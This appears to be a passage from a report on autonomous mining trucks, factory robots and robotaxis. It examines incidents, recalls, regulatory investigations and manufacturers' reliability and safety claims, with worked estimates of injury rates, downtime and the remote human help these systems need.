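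The most common type of incident in the summaries, with 18 cases, was a manned vehicle entering a truck's path. Seven of these ended in a collision. In August 2014, a truck turned into a new turning loop at about 40 km/h and hit a water cart. A controller had released the loop in the system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the crews about it. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's intended path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

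These screens can help drivers or distract them. One light-vehicle driver came within about four metres of a truck while looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. A water-cart driver misread the map at night, with a floodlight shining on the windscreen, and stopped three metres away.

People may also learn to trust the trucks too much. In January 2018, a light-vehicle driver who should have given way drove through a junction less than ten metres in front of a truck and didn't report it. The truck had already braked. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect the driver was counting on it to brake, and point out that the same manoeuvre on a wet road could easily be fatal.

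Recovery work caused another collision in October 2018. A worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it manually up a ramp, into a lane where a driverless truck was passing. The restarted truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this to the worker.

In February 2019, a truck reversing at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection came back, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked one. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree, and a system that reverses into an obstacle it has already detected does not seem to be working properly, unless a person told it to proceed.

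In a similar accident later in 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer collided with a manned excavator, according to an investigation by the New South Wales regulator. A trainee under instruction was supervising three dozers from a remote station. A written procedure required manned machines to keep out of a dozer's working slot, but the excavator had moved beyond the end of the windrow that separated it from the dozer.

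Human drivers also crash haul trucks, and sometimes die. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul-truck accidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. When two driverless trucks collide, nobody is in either cab. Most of the remaining danger is to people in smaller vehicles and on foot, and a mine can reduce it by keeping them out of the area where the trucks operate.

### Komatsu's claim of no injuries

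Komatsu claims that its autonomous haulage system has had no system-related injuries. The records from Western Australia don't refute this, because Jimblebar used Caterpillar's trucks and the incident summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote don't name the manufacturer. The large drop in injuries at Jimblebar makes the claim more believable, since most injuries used to come from sitting in the cab.

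The number of "system-related" injuries depends on how the term is defined. Three technicians were injured at Jimblebar while working on driverless trucks. One hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, which could have happened with any truck. Another was hurt during testing when a truck's retarder, a kind of brake, engaged suddenly. The third put a hand into a spinning lidar sensor that looked stationary. The lidar injury clearly came from the new technology, but a manufacturer could still class it as a maintenance accident.

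At Jimblebar's rate of six injuries per million hours, a fleet of 500 trucks that each ran 6,000 hours a year would have about 18 injuries a year, or six counting only the lidar injury. These rates are very uncertain because they are based on three cases and one case, but a large fleet would need to be much safer than Jimblebar to run for many years with no injuries. It seems more likely that Komatsu's claim excludes injuries during refuelling, testing and repair.

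The claim also leaves out near misses. If the worker who stepped aside in December 2019 had been a second slower, the regulator would have been investigating a death or serious injury from the same network fault and misunderstanding. Even then, a manufacturer could have argued that the software worked as designed and human error caused the injury. To make the claim testable, Komatsu would need to publish its trucks' operating hours and every injury to anyone working around them, with a reason for each one it excludes.

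## Factory case studies and robot trials

Factories are in some ways easier than mines to run without people, because they are sheltered from rain and the owner can make every part arrive in the same position. These conditions have let manufacturers leave metal-cutting machines running unattended overnight since the 1980s. Assembly is much harder, and even the plants best known for lights-out production employ people where parts vary or need checking. Robots controlled by neural networks may take over some of that work, but their developers are much more willing to publish running hours than the number of times someone had to help.

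### FANUC's robot factories

FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots and machine tools, uses its own robots to build its products. A popular claim is that its plants can run for 30 days with nobody inside. Industrial Automation India repeats the claim, but adds that people are essential for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* claims less, mentioning unmanned operation "for long hours, including nights and weekends" only for the factories that machine parts. A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, a twelfth of 30 days.

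FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the largest of these plants, which opened in 2018. A robot picks metal workpieces out of a jumbled pile with a magnet or a suction hand. Each workpiece goes to one of 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera locates the workpiece and a robot loads it into the machine. If the camera can't find the workpiece, the system repeats the step instead of stopping. After machining, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges, and another system feeds it to a measuring machine.

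FANUC describes everything at Tsukuba as automated "from input to output", but the same account lists visual inspection and screw inspection as still difficult to automate. It also mentions climate control that helps prevent heatstroke, which implies that people work there. At a newer plant, which took over the machining of motor parts in June 2024, FANUC improved the ventilation to protect workers from cutting-fluid mist, according to its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. Neither account gives a headcount or the length of a typical unattended run.

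Automation varies more across FANUC's assembly plants. Robots do every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronic units that power motors, from mounting circuit boards to testing. But workers assemble the heavy parts of its moulding machines alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people. The same site may therefore have both staffed and unstaffed halls.

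### Why machining came first

*Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) described a new factory that relied mainly on robots to tend machine tools and assemble motors. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) reported a case study of 72 hours of unmanned machining. Long unattended runs therefore predate the neural networks in today's driverless cars and provide little evidence of what those networks can do.

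Machining suits unattended work because a metal block is rigid and a clamp holds it still, so the same program cuts the same shape every time. A probe can measure the result, and people can do the difficult jobs in advance. According to Seisanzai Japan, operators at the machine-tool maker Okuma make small batches by day, and robots machine medium-sized batches at night.

The run ends when the cell needs something that nobody prepared. If each part takes 20 minutes, a machine needs 180 workpieces to run for a 60-hour weekend, and Tsukuba's 52 to 78 machines would need 9,360 to 14,040. The cells also need sharp tools, cutting fluid and somewhere to put the metal shavings. FANUC's motor-parts plant has automated some of this set-up work, including supplying cutting fluid and changing the jaws that grip parts in a lathe. The cells need inspection too, because a tool that chips on Friday night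 could spoil every part made until Monday. FANUC reduces this risk by monitoring its machines for changes in accuracy.

Assembly is harder because fewer things stay constant. A cable or rubber seal changes shape when a gripper touches it, and a slightly bent screw can jam the feeder. A person who feels a connector catch will wiggle it, while a robot on a fixed path pushes harder or stops. Each new product may need different grippers, feeders and programs, so a plant that often changes products spends more of its time on set-up. Final inspection can also turn up faults that nobody anticipated.

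### Tesla's retreat in 2018

Tesla ran into several of these problems when it tried to automate much of the Model 3's assembly. The company had aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but didn't reach that rate until the middle of 2018. Elon Musk told CBS in April 2018 that Tesla had removed an elaborate network of conveyor belts that had not worked. Robots also struggled to pick up fluffy glass-fibre mats and lay them on the battery pack. Tesla then tested the car without the mats and found that it didn't need them. The company also added an assembly line in a large tent, with much more manual work. Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his mistake.

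Tesla later worked largely on removing assembly steps. From 2020 it cast the rear underbody of the Model Y in large pieces, replacing about 70 separate parts. In 2023 it presented a plan to build sections of a car separately and join them at the end, which gives workers and robots better access to each section. It later adopted this method for the Cybercab. A plant can therefore become more automated without more capable robots if engineers make the product easier for robots to build.

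### Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing

Xiaomi's factory in the Changping district of Beijing opened in February 2024. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* says it operates with no human workers on site, but the other accounts don't support this. New Atlas quotes Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as claiming only that "100% of the key processes are automated". Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) says robots do "the majority" of the work. TechSpot noticed a handful of people in a control room in the company's own video.

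*Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) gives the most detail about the production steps. Machines place components on circuit boards, and robot arms move up to 40 boards at a time to the test equipment. Another robot adds cushioning and steel plates. Other machines attach the back cover and check water resistance, appearance, battery use, sound, camera and display. People load components into the machines at the start and move finished phones to the packaging equipment at the end. The 11 production lines run around the clock. Duc doesn't say how many people work there, and the photographs came from Xiaomi.

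The production speeds in these accounts are also inconsistent. The plant's stated capacity is about 10 million phones a year, or one every 3.2 seconds across all 11 lines. A phone every second would be three times that capacity. The six seconds in Duc's title is probably the interval between finished phones at some production rate, since building one phone must take longer than that, given all those tests.

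There is little independent observation of the plant. A group from Tsinghua University (2025) toured it and reported that automated maintenance reduces manual oversight, which implies that some oversight remains. Xiaomi also has a newer air-conditioner plant in Wuhan, which All About Industries describes as needing "very few" workers and engineers. Without a number, we can't compare its staffing with that of an ordinary plant.

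The share of automated steps can be a misleading guide to how much human labour a factory needs, as the body shop at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, shows. According to BMW Group, the shop has over 2,000 robots and 99% of its welding is automated, but it also has 1,000 team members, who build 1,450 car bodies a day. If all of them worked an eight-hour shift each day, that would be about 5.5 hours of human labour per body. Automating the last 1% of the welding would remove little of this labour, because most of it must be in other tasks, such as loading parts and checking quality.

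### What a success rate means for a line of robots

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at a 60-second task fails about once every 100 minutes. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 17 hours. The table covers 20 such robots, assuming independent failures that a worker takes two minutes each to clear. In a linked line with no stock of parts between stations, one failure stops all 20 robots. For the last column, the robots are assumed to work separately through an unattended ten-hour night, so each one stays stopped after its first failure.

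| Success rate | One robot fails every | Some robot among 20 fails every | Time a linked line of 20 keeps running | Output of 20 separate robots on an unattended night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 71% | 17% of maximum |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 50 minutes | 96% | 75% |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 8 hours | 99.6% | 97% |

At a 99% success rate, one worker could keep 20 separate robots running by spending about 40% of the shift clearing failures, but the same robots would be nearly useless in a lights-out plant. At 99.9%, they would need only about 4% of a worker's time by day, but if left overnight, nine of the 20 would usually have stopped by morning. A success rate high enough to save a lot of labour can therefore be far too low for unattended production.

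Repeating a failed step, as FANUC's robots do, greatly reduces how often a robot gets stuck. If a robot that succeeds 99% of the time detects each failure and retries once with the same chance of success, it gets stuck only once in 10,000 tasks. But real failures are not independent. A bent part is likely to make the second attempt fail too, and a robot that doesn't detect a failure won't retry at all.

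### Figure's robot at BMW

Figure AI, a Californian company, tested its humanoid robot Figure 02 in the body shop at BMW's Spartanburg plant. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed three of them on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote in February 2025 that a "fleet" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, and only outside production hours. By April, Figure had moved to live production, still with one robot doing a single task.

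Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and that it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts over the 11-month deployment. At three parts per load, that is one load for each of the 30,000 cars, a number the body shop produces in about three weeks.

| Measure | Figure's target | Result |
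|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | About 150 seconds on average, calculated from the totals |
| All three parts placed correctly | Over 99% of cycles in each shift | Not published |
| Times a person paused or reset the robot | None per shift | Not published |

The robot may have met its target despite the 150-second average, because it may have spent much of its running time waiting for the welding robots or for a stopped line. It had become faster, since BimmerLife (2024) reported that Figure had to cut four minutes from the cycle to meet production standards. But the totals come to about 720 parts per ten-hour shift, below the 1,000 placements a day that Figure advertised in November 2024.

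The two reliability targets, 99% accuracy and no interventions, also measure different things. A robot that met the 84-second cycle for ten hours would complete about 430 loads, so 99% accuracy would allow four bad ones per shift. A shift could include four bad loads and no interventions only if the robot corrected them itself, or if Figure didn't count a worker straightening a part. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" shaped its next design, so some interventions occurred, and somebody must have been close enough to pause or reset the robot. The company names the forearm as the most common hardware failure but doesn't say how many failures occurred.

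Its successor, Figure 03, has a harder job at the same plant. It takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them in the right order on a trolley for the assembly line, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. A reporter for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* watched it do this in 2026, so there is independent evidence that the robot can do the task, but none of how reliably it does so. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration", and Humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics* notes that BMW disclosed neither a cycle rate nor the number of robots.

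Other deployments are at a similar or earlier stage. BMW Group is bringing humanoid robots to production in Germany for the first time. Fortune mentions a deal for Agility Robotics' humanoids to move containers in a warehouse for the clothing company Spanx. People were still faster than the robots in August 2026, as the title of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) indicates.

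### A 200-hour package-sorting test

Figure's longest public test took place in May 2026 at its own headquarters. Figure 03 robots picked up packages, found the barcode and placed each package barcode-down on a conveyor. The company had planned to livestream an eight-hour shift but kept going. Live in the Future's *Figure AI’s Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* gives the final totals, which work out to about 2.9 seconds per package. In a ten-hour race, an intern averaged 2.79 seconds per package and the robot 2.83.

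In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a hobbyist's notes from watching the stream, Timm (2026) observed that the robots swapped about every hour and concluded that continuous work needed three of them. Timm suspected that they swapped because their batteries ran down and they needed to cool. A company would therefore have to buy and maintain three robots to fill one post, although faster charging might reduce that number.

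Adcock reported "zero failures" early in the run, but Timm noted a soft package falling off the conveyor. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* also reports a couple of packages sorted wrongly in the part its reporter watched. Adcock's statement fits these observations only if "failure" means that the robots stopped working. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 250 mis-sorted packages over the whole run, and a warehouse would need someone to find them.

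Some viewers also suspected that people were controlling the robots remotely. TechRadar's reporter was not convinced, and the evidence was weak, mainly a robot that touched its head as if adjusting a headset. Still, a video can't rule out occasional remote help, and an outside auditor with access to the control logs could easily have settled the question. The test is good evidence that the hardware can endure long repetitive work, but weaker evidence of how the robots would perform in customers' warehouses, where Figure doesn't choose the packages and conveyors.

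### Learned robots in a laundry and a warehouse

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, develops neural networks that can control many kinds of robot. Its published autonomy percentages are more informative than a claim of zero failures because they show that people helped. In February 2026 it described two partners' live deployments. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a folding robot from Weave Robotics ran autonomously 92% of the time at a laundry. Physical Intelligence reports that a robot from Ultra packed orders at a customer's warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon gives Ultra's packing rate as 165 orders an hour.

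If 96.4% is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of packages, about 48 of the shift's 1,320 needed help. Either way, the robot was far from ready to run overnight alone, but it could save a lot of labour. By the fan-out formula, one person could support up to 28 robots that each needed help 3.6% of the time, or 12 at the laundry's 8%. Real limits would be lower because robots sometimes need help at the same moment. Ultra's share is close to that of Cruise's cars, which received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in 2023.

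Human help also supplies training data. According to AI Engineer, people step in when the model in Ultra's system needs help, and the system learns from the results. Physical Intelligence found that including Weave's data in the model's initial training halved interventions and cut missed grasps by 42%. This is encouraging for a robot that stays in one place, but it also suggests that robots may need considerably more help when they first arrive at a new site, because no data from that site exists yet.

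*π\*0.6* (2025), an earlier paper from the company, describes one way to learn from such corrections. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. A second network estimates how well each attempt is progressing, so that training can favour actions that improved the outcome. Engineers then retrain the model on the whole batch of attempts and repeat the process. On some of the harder tasks, which included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. In one session the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

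Halving failures is a large improvement, but a robot with a 99% success rate would need more than three halvings to reach 99.9%, and more than three again to reach 99.99%. Whether the gains will continue that far is the main uncertainty for unattended work. The laundry results do show that robots can now work with flexible materials, which Tesla's robots failed to handle in 2018.

### Remote helpers in warehouses

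Remote workers were helping warehouse robots before the current generation of models. Kindred, a Canadian company, put sorting robots in the clothing retailer Gap's warehouses, and remote "pilots" took over when a robot couldn't grasp an item. Plus One Robotics of Texas sells a similar service, in which a robot sends a picture of a difficult item and a remote worker shows it where to grip. The company advertises that one worker can support up to 50 robots, which is a supplier's best case but plausible if each robot needs only a few seconds of help at a time.

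A robot can also leave difficult items to people on site. Amazon said in 2025 that its touch-sensing Vulcan robots could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and would ask a person to handle the rest. If the other 25% go straight to people, the robot may have a very low intervention rate while the warehouse still needs many workers. Interpreting the rate therefore requires knowing which work the operator left out, as it does with a taxi's operating limits.

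A stuck warehouse arm is much easier to deal with than a stuck driverless taxi, because it can put the item aside and pick up the next one, and it doesn't block ambulances while it waits. Warehouses can therefore use learned robots profitably at success rates that would be unacceptable on a road.

### Repairs, downtime and injuries

Public data on factory downtime are scarce. MfgRobots' *BMW Spartanburg Plant Sets Global Benchmark with World‑Class OEE* reports 98.5% availability for equipment in the plant's assembly department, or about nine minutes of downtime in a ten-hour shift, with people on hand to make repairs. If a fault that takes nine minutes to repair happened at midnight in an empty plant and the first technician arrived at six, the equipment would be down for just over six hours.

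The owner can keep a technician on call, install spare machines or store enough parts between stations to keep the rest of the line running. All three cost money, and the first means that the lights-out plant again needs a person. It may be cheaper to run only the most reliable steps overnight and leave changeovers, inspection and difficult assembly for the day shift, as Okuma does with its small batches.

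Robots can also injure workers during repairs. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved a stationary robot that struck a worker while moving under its own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Forty-one deaths is a small number for 26 years, but Layne had no count of the hours people spent near robots, so he couldn't calculate the risk per hour.

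An empty production floor removes most of this danger while the machines are running. The remaining risk falls on the technician who enters to clear a jam, as it did on the two workers who went to collect the stopped trucks in Western Australia. Factories have a simpler safeguard than mines, since opening the gate in a robot's fence normally cuts the robot's power. Humanoids that walk among workers have no such fence, and Figure has not published injury or near-miss data for its robots' 1,250 hours at BMW. Even if there were no injuries, 1,250 hours would provide very little evidence about rare accidents.

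## What investigations of road failures found

Public bodies look into driverless taxi failures because a taxi that stops in the street can hold up an ambulance, whereas a robot that jams in a fenced factory cell holds up its owner's production. Some of what they find becomes public, but the evidence is still incomplete. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of accidents but can't order a recall, has published only preliminary reports on its two Waymo investigations from January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months. Recall filings and submissions to regulators provide some of the missing evidence, though the companies themselves write many of them.

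### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation helped to black out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

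Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission give Waymo's and the city's accounts of the day. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January, and the city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
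| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo blocks on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another Waymo, which is blocking a fire unit on its way to a burning building |
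| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff call again to ask when help will reach the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of Waymo cars causing trouble reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The dispatcher who called about the blocked fire unit was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the city had first told the companies to keep their cars out of the area.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so the software could generally handle them. Problems began when requests from the cars arrived faster than people could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer stood at junctions and added to the congestion, which Waymo lists among the reasons its cars stopped, so the backlog probably made itself worse.

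Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not clear the streets quickly, because the cars already out still had to park or return to their depots through the same junctions. This may explain why the city received most of its reports after 5:55 pm.

The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. They were also handling over 40% more emergency calls than usual at the time. The hotline was meant as the backup when remote assistance couldn't free a car, but the blackout overloaded both.

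The hotline had failed before, although Waymo called the combination of circumstances novel. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of about two per car. The commission defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, has a page on the later city hearing that mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but that is the number of events, not cars.

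Over 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders retrieved the cars in the other 63 or so, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way. The 96% includes cars that moved off after a remote worker confirmed that the junction was clear, and the commission's definition implies that most cars needed help of this kind. Waymo objects that nobody can tell whether the help was necessary without reviewing each stop. Some of its cars may have been queuing behind other traffic.

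Waymo also argues that the total doesn't indicate its effect on traffic, because not every stop involved a dark signal. This is partly convincing, since a car stuck in a queue adds little delay, but a car that can't move blocks the lane whatever the reason. Even if every stop had lasted only the minimum two minutes, the stops would add up to 53 hours. The actual figure must be higher, but Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

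Waymo and the city also disagree about how often public employees had to move the cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city found at least four in its records and thinks there were more, because crews don't write reports about taxis during an emergency. At the March hearing, the city's emergency management director said that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo's representatives accepted that this was not the responders' job.

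### What Waymo changed

Waymo's January filing describes two changes. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. By the March hearing, Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

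Marking a region should help the most, because one human decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. But it also removes a check Waymo once thought worthwhile, so safety depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but workers gave confirmation during an unknown number of them.

The new tools are also fairly specific to power cuts, but San Francisco is worried about a major earthquake, in which fires, damaged roads and a failing phone network could affect the cars at the same time. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, adds that some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout. Clearing such a jam means moving the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

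### Wuhan

The largest known robotaxi stoppage in China happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Baidu's Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, while *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says 80 to 100. Some stopped on elevated ring roads, where passengers waited for up to two hours. Other drivers rear-ended several of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

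According to the 凤凰网 article, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal risk response of stopping where they were. Police said only that they suspected a system failure, and by September Baidu had not published the cause or its remedy. If the article is right, the response was badly suited to the failure. Stopping in lane is reasonable for a car that can no longer sense its surroundings or steer, but these cars had apparently lost only their connection. Waymo designs its cars to keep driving after losing their connection until they find a suitable place to pull over.

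Passengers' experiences varied widely. In one car, the screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent in seconds and learned of a network fault. The door opened normally and the passenger got out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes how the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls. This passenger rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and no rescue crew came for a long time. Getting out was also much more dangerous on an elevated road than on a side street.

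The failures in San Francisco and Wuhan looked similar but had different causes. In San Francisco, the cars could still reach the remote centre, but too few staff were free to answer. In Wuhan, the cars couldn't reach the centre, so extra staff would have made little difference to the driving. They could still have answered the phones and collected passengers.

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and a few weeks later the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide. It began granting them again in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, users in some outer districts of Wuhan reported that they could hail cars again, although officials were still describing road tests in November. A draft national standard completed in June addresses the apparent cause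 by requiring the car to handle the situation with its own onboard system if the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights or a stop sign, unless a divider separates them from it. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in the 2025–26 school year, for at least two reasons.

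The software caused the first group of violations. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, according to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, determined that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The fault arose from combining the new prediction method, presumably meant as an improvement, with the rule against obstructing priority vehicles, which had caused no such problem before.

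Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. A week after the correction was complete, the road safety regulator NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 violations that Austin's school district had documented. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked whether Waymo would comply with the district's request to keep the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

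The case of 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. At about 7:55 am, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed the Waymo in the next lane. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it.

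The car had therefore behaved correctly until it received human advice. Despite the companies' assurances to Senator Markey, it then acted on a wrong answer about a bus it had already stopped for, possibly because it checks advice mainly against the risk of a collision and nobody was in its path. Such a check can't catch a wrong answer when the car relies on the worker for a fact it lacks. The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No".

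This worker was in the United States, so moving every overseas remote job there would not have prevented the error. Human drivers did no better, since they were at the wheel of five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. But each of those drivers made a separate decision, whereas a fault in Waymo's software or in its instructions to staff could affect thousands of cars.

The violations continued. The NTSB knew of another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. Either the new software didn't fully fix the original fault or the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong advice.

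### Cruise in October 2023

The best-known robotaxi accident also began with a human driver, who hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car made its usual response of pulling out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

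In Wuhan, Baidu's cars caused trouble by stopping in the road, whereas Cruise's car did its worst harm because it didn't stay where it was. An automated driving system can't choose the right minimal risk response unless it correctly identifies what has just happened, and it is most likely to get that wrong after an unusual crash.

Human support also failed after the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the first video the car sent to the remote centre showed the impact but not the dragging. Once Cruise's managers knew about the dragging, they tried to show regulators the full video, but connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for withholding information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive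 resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The software error alone might have led to a recall and a pause. Cruise's handling of it probably did more to end the service, because the regulator could no longer rely on what the company reported.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road in front of it, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but struck her with the right side of its front end. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

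A remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. Remote help would have been too slow to prevent a collision this sudden.

It isn't clear that the software made a mistake. The girl came from between stationary vehicles, so the car may have detected her very late, and 17 mph was well below the limit. But this was the morning drop-off, and the car had left a 15 mph zone only 40 feet earlier, less than two seconds' drive at that speed. When NHTSA opened its own investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars full of children. Investigators therefore have to assess whether the car drove cautiously enough as well as how quickly it reacted, and neither agency has reached a conclusion.

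### Floods and closed freeways

In the Texas flood of April 2026, the Waymo car identified a possibly impassable stretch of water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Because the car had detected the water, this was mainly a failure of planning. People at Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps to restrict where the cars could go until engineers could improve the software.

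Failures at freeway road works have been harder to fix. Waymo opened its freeway service to riders in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars entered construction zones in 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Some cars drove past signs closing the ramp. In other incidents, the software failed to recognise the closure or gave priority to avoiding another hazard (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Waymo took the cars off freeways, issued its sixth recall and began returning the cars to freeways in late July.

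The problem came back in November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and paused freeway trips in its other markets.

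Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

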